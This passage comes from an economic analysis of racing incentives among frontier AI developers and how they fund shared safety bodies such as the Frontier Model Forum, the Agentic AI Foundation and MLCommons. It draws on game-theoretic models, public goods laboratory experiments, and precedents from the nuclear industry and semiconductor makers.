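In the model, both forces would disappear if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, and each developer would bear the full hazard that its research added to the common frontier, so all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan presents this as an ideal. Actual releases come late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals can read them too.

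### Where the calibration fails

Gan's 18 months and 75% are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements of any developer. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on capability, then chooses κ so that the model produces that figure. Waiting costs and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 of the required 8.3 percentage points, and the contest supplies the rest by construction. The decomposition is therefore no more reliable than the assumed racing speed.

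When the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest's average share of it falls to 44%. Because Gan resets κ so that developers still spend 50% on capability, we can't use this comparison to judge whether greater danger would slow them down.

No value of κ works if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because developers would then spend more than 50% on capability even with no prize to win. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5–10%, below this limit. Gan replies that those estimates cover all possible futures, while the model describes a full-speed takeoff, where the risk should be higher. That is reasonable, but readers who put the risk from such a takeoff at 10% can't use the baseline decomposition.

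The calibration also fails if the takeoff takes less than about 13 months. The same total danger is then spread over fewer months, so each month a developer skips by rushing avoids more of it. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals spend 50% on capability does better by either slowing almost to a halt or racing flat out. If κ keeps its original value, all three developers race flat out, spending 95% on capability. The failure in this case is not reassuring, because it means that the race is faster than Gan assumed.

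### When self-interest slows a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, makes the main theoretical case for voluntary restraint. It models two firms that risk a shared disaster if the leader's capability exceeds a safe level, which safety research steadily raises. "Pacing" means that neither firm advances faster than the safe level rises, while "racing" means going at full speed.

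Let a firm's profit grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's, and let g be the speed of the safety threshold as a fraction of full speed. The outcome depends on the hazard of racing, averaged over the race in a suitable way:

| Hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

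The lower limit is the profit growth each firm gives up if both slow down. If the danger is smaller than that, the firms would prefer to race even if they could trust each other. The upper limit is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone while its rival races. If the danger is greater than that, a firm at the safety threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium.

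One of the paper's examples sets α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, so the limits are 0.5 and 1. At the example's hazard of 0.9, both outcomes are possible and both firms prefer pacing. But if a firm with a small lead expects its rival to race regardless, it races too, because slowing until the rival catches up would earn it about 1.5% less than racing at once. The firms are in the same position as the developers who each want a tribunal but won't pay first. Each needs a reason to expect restraint from the other, and a public agreement might provide one even if nobody could enforce it.

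Stronger business-stealing unexpectedly makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger, because each firm gains less when they all race. If β rises from 1 to 1.5 under a constant hazard, the lower limit falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and the upper limit stays at 1. θ, by contrast, directly reduced the value that a developer placed on a common benefit. Here a firm still cares only about its own profit, and any profit it loses because a rival survives would also be lost in a disaster.

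Faster safety research lowers both limits, to 0.1 and 0.2 if g rises to 0.9. It therefore favours pacing, whereas in Gan's model it made developers race faster. The results differ partly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other as they go, while Gan's choose one speed for the whole period. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model the research is free, and the threshold rises at a fixed rate whatever the firms do. Safety research is a public good that developers tend to under-fund. If they had to pay for it themselves and free-rode on each other, g would be lower and racing more likely.

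Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain when the danger lies between the two limits, because a firm can secretly build a lead equal to the delay before release multiplied by 1 − g. The paper's formula gives the longest delay at which pacing survives. With the same α, β and g, a constant hazard and a discount rate of 3, that delay is seven times as long at a hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6, because a more dangerous race is a stronger deterrent. Pacing fails below the lower limit however open firms are, and it survives any delay at or above the upper limit. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models therefore help most when the danger is moderate.

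Self-interest can therefore be enough to sustain pacing, but only where the danger is large and both firms know it. The model has two firms that differ only in how far ahead they start, while five developers would have to agree about the danger and about each other's intentions. However, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so any concern for the wider harm of a disaster would make pacing easier to sustain.

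Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* illustrates how far a race might go even when each firm can see the other stop. In one example, profit depends on both a firm's own technology and its market share. If the market is always split evenly, the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0, by which point the chance of disaster has reached 22%. If a technological lead wins market share at the moderate rate used in the paper's charts, the leader stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5, with a chance of disaster between 44% and 78%. In the equilibrium that the paper calculates for this case, the firms go to the upper end together. If visible stops are not immediate and each firm has little confidence that its rival is rational, the paper's later model has no equilibrium in which the firms stop before disaster.

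### More rivals and fewer resources

In the logarithmic example, adding identical developers raised the optimum but left the amount provided unchanged. In races, extra rivals can make outcomes worse in absolute terms. In Gan's model, going from two developers to four or five shortens the takeoff from 27.7 months to 14.6 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. With each newcomer, every developer has one more rival to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the common hazard.

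Gan assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, each of which must choose between speed and safety. They too find that fragmentation makes the race faster and more dangerous, even when newcomers add no resources to the industry, because the firms together shift resources from safety to speed.

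They also identify a critical market size, above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people) has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of them work, a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by the others, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the technology while building it as fast as they can. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind everyone, since such rules would free them from matching their rivals' speed.

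Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but whether it makes development safer or more dangerous depends on the same critical industry size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few competitors, because firms then put some of those resources into safety. Limits on computing power could therefore backfire in a small industry.

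Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about restraint by a single firm. In their model, if one firm can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all may end up better off. In Gan's model, the competitors' response depends on the size of the prize and is weak in the baseline. The difference matters for developers considering whether to lead by example, but neither model has been fitted to data on how real developers respond to each other.

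### When competition produces more safety

Rivalry doesn't always reduce safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies ordinary failures, such as toxic output or bad advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. It considers a single provider that supplies a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agencies face fines and reputational damage from such mistakes. They can pay for extra safety training on their own data, and the provider can improve the model for all of them.

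Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from the others, but these gains largely cancel out when they all reduce accidents. Tsoy's formulas imply that five agencies with moderately similar services would aim for about 53% more safety training than would maximise their joint profits, if accident costs fall in proportion to the amount of training. When their services are close enough substitutes, they exceed even the level that maximises profits plus consumers' gains from the market. That measure leaves out any harm accidents do to consumers, so it can't show that the spending is excessive for society.

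The provider, by contrast, invests too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but it recovers only part of that value through the fees it negotiates with each. Under subscription fees, the share it recovers equals its bargaining power, which plays the same role as a member's share of the group's gain in Olson's argument. If its bargaining power is one half, its training data are moderately useful for the agencies' purposes, and the agencies do some training of their own, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would be best for the industry. It has even less reason to invest if it charges for each unit of use.

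The agencies differ from the developers in Gan's model because they bear the losses from their own accidents, and safety helps them win customers. Gan's developers share the losses from a catastrophe, and safety work slows them down in a race for a prize. A standards body that helps customers compare ordinary failures may therefore find willing funders among companies that sell AI products, while work on catastrophic risks has to overcome both free-riding and the pressure to race.

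Tsoy finds that the agencies would together be willing to pay the provider for the missing safety work, but fees negotiated one at a time don't produce that payment. If the agencies set up a common fund, each would get a safer model whether or not it contributed.

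## What developers pay for shared institutions today

Frontier developers already pay into a few common institutions, and the tax returns of American non-profits make some of the accounts public. The sums are tiny compared with what the same companies spend on their own models. That alone doesn't mean they are too small, because an institution's budget doesn't show what it could have done with more money.

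### The Frontier Model Forum and its research fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit that develops common safety practices and passes warnings between companies. Members' fees fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*.

Those totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 a year. The four founders would owe $2 million, and the six members since Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 would owe $3 million. The tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, is also consistent with that fee, because it shows that the Frontier Model Forum was still waiting for exactly $500,000 at the end of that year. A company must commit to at least three years of financial support and take part in workshops, according to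 the Forum's *Membership* page.

In its first year the Forum spent $1.03 million of its $2 million. It hired its director in October 2023 and its next employee the following March. It spent $202,278 on legal fees, about a fifth of all spending.

A separate AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers. Its $12 million came from the four founding developers and from philanthropic donors, including the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum reports only the combined sum, but even if the developers had given all of it, they would have averaged $3 million each over more than two years. The philanthropists' money may also have crowded out some of the developers' own giving. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round of grants and $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025, an average of $400,000 per grant. One recipient, SecureBio, built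 a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone troubleshoot virology experiments.

### Bodies with a wider membership

The Agentic AI Foundation oversees open protocols that connect AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to data and software tools. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page lists prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation: $350,000 for Platinum membership, $200,000 for Gold, and $5,000 to $75,000 for Silver, depending on headcount. Platinum members get a guaranteed seat on the governing board, and all eight Platinum memberships are taken. It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* lists the eight members as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

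The foundation started with 18 Gold and 23 Silver members. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced another 18 Gold and 79 Silver members in February 2026, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) announced 4 more Gold and 27 more Silver in May. Assuming that the fees are annual, that every member pays the list price and that none has left, the Platinum and Gold members pay a total of $10.8 million a year and the 129 Silver members pay at least another $600,000. The five frontier developers among the Platinum members pay $1.75 million of that, or at most about 15%.

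If the Forum's fee is flat, the same five companies pay the Forum $2.5 million. They give less to the Agentic AI Foundation, but its income is nearly four times the Forum's because companies such as JPMorgan Chase, Lenovo and Stripe also pay. These companies want their products to work with agents, and membership gives them publicity and a say in the protocols.

MLCommons, an engineering consortium, builds benchmarks for AI hardware and models. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists dues of $90,000 a year for a company with at least 500 employees, plus an equal joining fee, and announces an increase from June 2025. Academics and individuals can join free. According to the tax return on Siviq, dues brought in $3.1 million in 2024 and sponsorship $4.4 million. A company must be a member to submit results to the main performance benchmarks, but anyone may join the group that works on AILuminate, the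 consortium's benchmark for AI risk. Dues from companies that join to submit performance results may therefore help to fund AILuminate, which MLCommons gives away.

The Partnership on AI brings companies, researchers and civil society groups together to discuss AI's effects and draft recommendations. Its revenue was $9.0 million in 2024, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026), up from $6.5 million the year before, when it ran a deficit of $1.5 million. Contributions and grants made up $8.4 million of the 2024 revenue. These may include money from foundations and from companies that don't build frontier models, so developers gave at most $8.4 million.

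The Appia Foundation comes closest to the standards body in the five-developer example. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched it in June to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can apply to AI systems. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its 13 initial members. The launch announcement did not mention dues or a budget.

None of these bodies rules on disputes between developers, so developers appear to spend nothing on a tribunal. Zero spending was one of the two equilibria in the threshold example, but we would also expect it if developers had few disputes they wanted an outsider to settle.

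### Government money and gifts in kind

Taxpayers contribute much more. In October 2026 the British government promised an extra £120 million to its AI Security Institute, which tests the most powerful models before release (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). At $1.33 to the pound, that is about $160 million, or 53 times the Forum's fiscal 2025 revenue, although the institute may spend it over several years.

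The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute, and techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) counts the increase as a win. An industry that persuades a government to fund a shared institution doesn't have to solve its own free-rider problem. Government funding also serves the public, because a tester is more credible when the companies it tests don't fund it.

The same package included a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, with £165 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits usually cost a developer less than their price. According to RTTNews' *OpenAI revenue surges to $13 bln but losses continue to mount*, OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion on sales of about $13 billion, or about 58 cents per dollar of sales. At that rate, the full £200 million would cost the two companies about £115 million.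 The cost will be lower if researchers leave credits unused, and higher if computing power is so scarce that the credits displace paying customers.

Even a quarter of that estimate would exceed all that the Forum and its fund had reported receiving by fiscal 2025. But the gift supports one government's programme and does not pay for common rules among developers. The donors can also publicise it easily, and it gets researchers used to their products.

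Staff time is harder to measure than cash. The Forum's tax return lists its directors, who come from the member companies, as unpaid and working an hour a week. Four directors each giving 50 hours a year, at an assumed $500 an hour, would add only $100,000. The specialists who attend working groups could add more. If each of the six members lent the equivalent of two full-time staff, each costing $500,000 a year, their time would be worth $6 million a year, twice the Forum's cash revenue.

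Developers also give away code. The Agentic AI Foundation began with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, OpenAI's AGENTS.md and Block's goose, as DBTA's *The Linux Foundation Announces the Formation of the Agentic AI Foundation* reported. The companies spent money writing these but little handing them over, and each gains if others adopt its format.

### Beside developers' own spending

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The table compares the shared institutions with these figures.

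| Item | Period | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023–June 2024 | $2.0 million | Members' dues | Siviq |
| Frontier Model Forum | Fiscal 2025 | $3.0 million | Operating revenue | Frontier Model Forum |
| AI Safety Fund | Since late 2023 | $12 million | Developers and philanthropists together | Frontier Model Forum |
| Agentic AI Foundation | May 2026 | At least $11.4 million a year | Estimate from list prices, $1.75 million of it from frontier developers | Agentic AI Foundation |
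| MLCommons | 2024 | $7.8 million | Dues, sponsorship and investment income | Siviq |
| Partnership on AI | 2024 | $9.0 million | All revenue | Partnership on AI |
| UK AI Security Institute | Announced October 2026 | £120 million | Extra government funding | The Straits Times |
| UK biosecurity initiative | Announced October 2026 | Up to £200 million | Credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic | techUK |
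| OpenAI's research and development | 2024 | $7.8 billion | Own spending | RTTNews |
| OpenAI's research and development | 2025 | $19.2 billion | Own spending | RTTNews |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue | Start of 2024, 2025 and 2026 | $2.1 billion, $6.5 billion and $30 billion | Combined annualised revenue | Epoch AI |

If OpenAI paid $500,000 to the Forum and $350,000 to the Agentic AI Foundation, the two fees came to about 0.004% of its research and development costs in 2025, or 23 minutes of that spending. Contributions would still be small by comparison if frontier developers had supplied all of the four American bodies' latest annual income and the whole AI Safety Fund. Assuming every Silver member of the Agentic AI Foundation paid the top rate, the total would be about $52 million, or 0.27% of OpenAI's research and development costs that year.

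The comparison is not quite fair, because more than half of OpenAI's research and development costs went on services from Microsoft. A body that convenes experts and writes guidance doesn't need to spend on that scale. One that tests frontier models would need a good deal of computing power, which is one reason credits and access matter.

### What a small budget can show

Free-riding would explain the small budgets, but so would several less worrying facts. The Forum is new and couldn't spend half of what it had in its first year, so doubling the dues would mostly have added to its unspent money. Its revenue may also grow later, as MLCommons's did. ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* records revenue of $1.4 million in 2020 and $2.3 million in 2021, less than the Forum raised in its first two years, and $7.8 million by MLCommons's fifth year.

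The Forum's work may also be cheap. Expert meetings and short technical reports need only a small staff, and more money might not improve them much. On one of the quadratic benefit curves described earlier, free-riding developers still provided 71% of the best amount for the group.

Antitrust law is a further reason for caution, because rivals that agree on common limits may face lawsuits. MLCommons reduces this risk by notifying the US authorities when its membership changes. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*, the filing can limit antitrust plaintiffs to their actual damages instead of three times that amount. The Forum's legal bills are consistent with similar worries, though any new organisation needs lawyers to write its rules. But fear of antitrust law explains a narrow agenda better than a low fee,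 because it should restrict what members discuss more than how much they pay.

Developers may also prefer to keep safety work in-house. If OpenAI had devoted 1% of its 2025 research and development spending to safety, that would have been $192 million, 64 times the Forum's revenue. Some in-house work needs confidential access to a model and would make little sense anywhere else. Other work may repeat what rivals are doing because nobody has paid for a shared version, in which case the in-house spending results from free-riding.

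Between the start of 2024 and the start of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled, while the Forum's income per member apparently stayed at $500,000. In models of voluntary giving, a developer with more at stake gives more, even when it free-rides. A constant payment looks more like a fee that the members agreed among themselves. So the Forum's $3 million probably isn't Nash provision, and formulas that start from Nash provision can't be used to calculate the Forum's optimal funding.

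Using them anyway shows how little can be inferred from the budget. If $3 million were the Nash provision of six identical developers, the joint optimum would be $4.25 million on the first quadratic curve (a = 3), $18 million on the logarithmic curve and $108 million on the square-root curve. The surplus loss would be about $3 million, $17 million and $75 million a year, respectively. If the six members had instead chosen the fee that was best for them as a group, $3 million would already be their joint optimum, though it might be well below the social optimum.

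Comparing institutions gives better evidence than the size of any one budget. The Agentic AI Foundation and MLCommons, which sell board seats, publicity or the right to submit results, raise more than the Forum does. This fits Olson's point about members-only benefits, but the evidence is weak. Both bodies have far more potential payers than the Forum, which admits only companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale, and their engineering work may also cost more.

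To estimate the optimal level of funding, researchers would need evidence of what additional money would achieve. The AI Safety Fund could publish how many strong proposals it turned down for lack of money. Developers could show an independent accountant what they spend on tests that a shared body might run once for all of them. If the Forum's budget rose sharply, researchers could check whether members adopted more of its recommendations or only attended more meetings. Such records would be more reliable than developers' own statements of what the institution is worth to them. To find the social optimum, researchers would also have to estimate how much the institution reduces harm to outsiders.

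### When present funding would be too low

Samuelson's condition can be used to test whether the Forum's present funding is too low without knowing the whole benefit curve. Funding is too low if another $1 million a year would be worth more than $167,000, a sixth of the cost, to each of its six members. If it would also be worth less than $1 million to each, free-riding can keep funding too low, because no member would gain by paying the full amount alone.

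In 2025, OpenAI spent more than $167,000 on research and development every five minutes, on average. A company can still waste a sum that small, so its size doesn't prove that the institution would be worth the money.

Shared testing could save members more than it costs. The AI Safety Fund's grants average $400,000, so another $1 million would pay for two or three more projects. Suppose each project produces a test that two of the six members would otherwise have built separately for $400,000 each. Each shared test then saves $800,000, so the extra $1 million saves the group $2 million. If only one member would have built the test, the savings equal the cost, and the shared version is worthwhile only if the other five benefit from it. If members don't trust a shared test and build their own anyway, it saves nothing.

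Accidents could justify the money even without such savings. Suppose a serious accident would cost the six developers $10 billion between them, shared equally, and everyone else another $90 billion. The next $1 million a year is worth spending if it lowers the annual chance of that accident by more than the following amounts:

| Whose losses count | Loss from the accident | Reduction in annual chance needed |
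|---|---|---|
| One developer | $1.7 billion | 6 in 10,000 |
| All six developers | $10 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Developers and the public | $100 billion | 1 in 100,000 |

If spending another million would lower the chance by 3 in 10,000, the six developers should spend it as a group, but none would do so alone. If it would lower the chance by only 5 in 100,000, the developers would not spend it even under a perfect agreement, and only a payer acting for the public would have a reason to.

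The losses are hypothetical, but the thresholds are easy to adjust because doubling a loss halves the risk reduction needed. With losses this large, the thresholds are so low that a few useful projects might well meet them. No evaluation could confirm this, because accidents on this scale are too rare for anyone to detect a change in risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. The argument that developers pay too little to prevent catastrophes therefore depends on judgments about the danger and the quality of the next project. The argument based on duplicated testing, by contrast, could be settled using developers' own accounts.

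## What experiments and other industries show about voluntary contributions

Earlier sections assumed that a developer contributes only while each additional dollar it gives brings it at least a dollar of benefit. Economists have tested this assumption in laboratories for decades, mostly on students playing for small sums, and found that people give more than it predicts. Industries in which rivals funded a shared institution are a closer comparison to AI developers than these students are, but there are few such industries and no control groups.

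### What people give when benefits are linear

*Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (Ledyard 1994) describes a typical experiment in which four students each receive $5 and privately choose how much of it to put in an envelope. The experimenter doubles the total and divides it equally among the four, so each dollar returns 50 cents to the student who gave it. In theory nobody should give anything, but the students usually give $8 to $12 in total, which is 40–60% of the $20 that would earn the group the most.

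People usually contribute less as a public goods game is repeated. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) cite a review of 12 experiments in which people gave 40–60% of their money in the first rounds. By the final round, 73% of the 1,042 participants gave nothing. Contributions seldom disappear altogether, though. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Laury and Holt (2008) note that some persist even after 60 rounds.

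Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, trace the decline in contributions to people who are willing to contribute if others do, but want to give slightly less than them. These small shortfalls compound. If five developers each gave $10 million in the first year, and then 80% of the previous year's average every year after, each would give only $1.3 million in the tenth year.

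The marginal return has a large effect on contributions. In 1984, Isaac, Walker and Thomas ran ten-round experiments that varied the return (m) and the group size (n). The table gives their results as Ledyard reports them. The last column uses a formula from his survey, (1 − m)/(nm − 1), to calculate how much a participant must value each extra dollar of the group's total earnings before giving becomes worthwhile.

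| Group size | Marginal return | Average contribution | Value of a group dollar needed to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3 | 19% | $3.50 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 33% | $0.35 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 57% | $0.13 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 59% | $0.04 |

People contribute more when contributing requires less concern for the group. Contributions also declined less over time when the return was higher. At a return of 0.3, they fell from 43% in the first round to 17% in the last, but at 0.75 they fell only from 60% to 57%. In the linear example with five developers and a return of 0.4, each developer would have to value a dollar of the group's gain at 60 cents, which is a lot to expect of a competitor.

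In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) found that larger groups gave less when each member's return shrank as the group grew, for example because of crowding. When they held the return constant, groups of ten gave no less than groups of four.

Critics objected that ten people were too few to count as a large group. In response, Isaac, Walker and Williams ran 87 further experiments with 1,908 participants, in groups of up to 100 (*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 1994). To keep the experiments affordable, they mostly rewarded students with extra course credit. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to the optimum than groups of four and ten did. This contradicts the common view that larger groups always do worse, but it is consistent with the point that a newcomer takes nothing away from a non-rival good. Giving in groups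 of 40 fell to the level of the least generous small groups only when the experimenters cut the return to 0.03.

Many contributions look like mistakes, so concern for the group is not the whole explanation for giving. Ledyard describes an experiment by Saijo and Yamaguchi in which some participants got back about 1.4 for each unit they gave, so giving everything was best for them and for the group. With an ordinary payoff table, they still kept half their money. A more detailed table raised their contributions to 72%. When participants got back only 0.7 per unit, and so lost money by giving, the detailed table cut contributions from 34% to 20%. In both cases, people who understood the game better came closer to the Nash prediction.

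### What people give when benefits diminish

Mistakes are hard to tell from kindness in the linear game. The Nash prediction is that players contribute nothing, and nobody can contribute less than that, so every error looks like generosity. Experimenters therefore designed games with curved payoffs, like those in the section on diminishing benefits, where the Nash prediction lies between contributing nothing and contributing everything.

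In the experiments that Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund summarise in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, drawing partly on Laury and Holt's review, average contributions stayed near 50% of participants' money whether the Nash prediction was 20%, 25%, 35% or 50%. In most of these experiments, no more than a third of choices matched the prediction exactly. Participants who did not understand a complicated payoff formula and chose an amount in the middle would produce much the same pattern.

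Clearer payoffs bring behaviour closer to the theory. Menietti and colleagues replaced the payoff curves with a few straight segments and found that typical contributions moved to the Nash level as participants gained experience. Andreoni gave groups of three a complete table of payoffs for a game with curved payoffs. The Nash prediction was 3 tokens each, and the best contribution for the group was 6 each. Participants gave 2.84 on average, a provision ratio of 47% compared with the predicted 50%.

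Wolff (2025) finds that Nash equilibrium predicts average behaviour in a one-off game fairly well if the calculation includes people's measured willingness to match others as well as money. So the equilibrium method may be sound even when people aren't purely self-interested. Applying it to AI developers is difficult because it requires finding out what a company wants besides money.

### Punishment, promises and refunds

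Fehr and Gächter tested what happens when people can punish free-riders at their own expense. They put 112 students in Zurich into anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student received 20 tokens and could contribute them at a return of 0.4, the same as in the five-developer example. In some sessions, students then saw what each of the others had given and could assign them punishment points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for that round by a tenth. The first two points cost the punisher one token each, and further points gradually cost more.

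A selfish player would never punish, because punishing costs tokens and brings nothing back in that round. The threat of punishment should therefore deter no one, and contributions should stay at zero. The table shows the averages in tokens, from the 1999 version of Fehr and Gächter's paper.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
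|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round, 82.5% of students in stable groups gave everything they had when punishment was possible, while 53% of the same students gave nothing when it was not. This result is striking because the students knew it was the last round, so neither giving nor punishing could influence anyone's later behavior.

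Punishment deters so well because a small amount can outweigh the gain from free-riding. If three students give 20 tokens and the fourth gives none, the free-rider earns 44 tokens instead of 32. If the other three each assign the free-rider one punishment point, they spend three tokens in total and the free-rider loses 13.2, more than the 12 gained by not contributing. Students often punished more heavily than this. In stable groups, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 points on average and lost about two-thirds of their earnings.

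In two extra sessions without punishment, Fehr and Gächter showed students every individual contribution, but giving did not rise. A public list of which developers have paid their dues may also achieve little unless someone acts on it.

Discussion increases contributions even when nothing enforces what people say. In an experiment by Dawes and colleagues that Ledyard describes, contributions rose from 31% to about 72% when participants could discuss the decision first. Later work suggested that promises accounted for much of the increase, but often only if everyone in the group made one. Everyone promised in only about half the groups of 14. Five developers should find it easier to agree, but a single company that declines to promise could still weaken the others' commitment.

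Threshold experiments are relevant to the tribunal example. In one, seven people each had $5 to keep or contribute, and everyone received $10 if at least five contributed. Under these rules, 64% contributed. A refund for failed attempts, as in an assurance contract, raised this only to 65%. When the experimenters instead removed the advantage of keeping the $5 while others paid, 93% contributed. With a threshold of three people, 51% contributed under the basic rules, 61% with the refund, and 86% without the free-rider's advantage. A tribunal may therefore gain more by excluding developers that do not pay than by offering refunds.

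The order of decisions can matter as much as the amount people are willing to give. When a project needed three contributors out of five, groups succeeded 14% of the time if everyone decided at once and 67% if they decided in turn, although people were about equally willing to contribute in both cases. Vetoes made groups less successful. Banks, Plott and Porter let any member reject the group's combined contributions and have the money returned. Members used the veto so often that only 13% of rounds produced anything, and groups achieved 8% of the possible gain, compared with 32% in earlier experiments without a veto. Developers might each want a veto over a shared institution's budget, but those vetoes could easily leave the institution unfunded.

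### Which results apply to companies

The effect of the marginal return should carry over to developers, because it works through money. Committing in turn should also help them, because it solves a coordination problem that self-interested companies face too. Conversation probably helps companies as well, though competition law limits what rivals may agree on.

The generous early contributions are a worse guide to how AI developers would behave. Companies employ people to work out what a payment will bring in, so they are more like the participants with detailed payoff tables, who gave less. A finance department can still misjudge the benefits of an institution that doesn't exist yet, but it is unlikely to choose half the budget just because that seems reasonable. Ledyard also reports that contributions fall as the stakes rise, and that they tend to be lower when members value the good differently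 and know it. Both conditions apply to developers deciding how to fund a large institution.

An executive may feel guilt, kindness or anger, but has to justify a payment to a board and investors on other grounds. Some of the behaviour these emotions produce is easy to justify commercially. Chaudhuri's survey of later experiments confirms that many people contribute more when they expect others to, and a board could have purely commercial reasons to approve a policy of paying if its rivals do.

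Punishment is harder to transfer to AI developers. A company may be unwilling to spend money disciplining a free-rider if all its competitors share the benefit. Rivalry gives companies another reason to punish, but a dangerous one, because a company that gains from a competitor's losses may also want to punish one that has paid its share. Developers would do better to agree on penalties in advance, such as suspension from the institution, and have someone else impose them.

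The evidence is mixed on whether people contribute more when their group stays the same. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, stable groups gave twice as much as changing ones, even without punishment. In an earlier experiment by Andreoni, stable groups gave less, 16.6 tokens out of 50 compared with 20.7. His groups had five members, and each contributed token returned half its value to every member. So a handful of developers who deal with each other for years won't necessarily cooperate, although unlike the students in these experiments, they know who their partners are and can sign contracts.

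### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By the end of the year, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and circulates lessons from incidents. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Members' dues rise with the number of reactors they operate, and by 2010 totaled roughly $100 million a year, or about $1 million per reactor.

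The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the operators' situation. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all of them. At the time, the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, could also make every operator pay up to $5 million per reactor if an accident exceeded the available insurance, whoever had caused it.

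Outsiders made it hard for nuclear operators to leave or ignore the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The operators' mutual insurer required membership, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close an unsafe plant. In 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. After the shutdown, INPO took its complaints to the company's board, and the top executives soon left.

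But the operators had a great advantage over AI developers because most were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers and could usually recover their costs through regulated electricity prices. A plant manager could explain a near-miss to another company without helping a competitor. In the terms used earlier, θ was close to zero. The shared danger was also large, and every operator had just seen it.

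### Chipmakers and a federal match

Fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded the research consortium SEMATECH in 1987, when Japanese competitors were taking much of their market. Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales each year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly matching the members' combined dues.

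These companies were competitors, but they had a common rival abroad and worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment that all of them needed. They kept their chip designs out of the consortium. AI developers could similarly share testing methods but not their models, although the two are harder to separate, for the reasons given in the earlier discussion of safety and capability.

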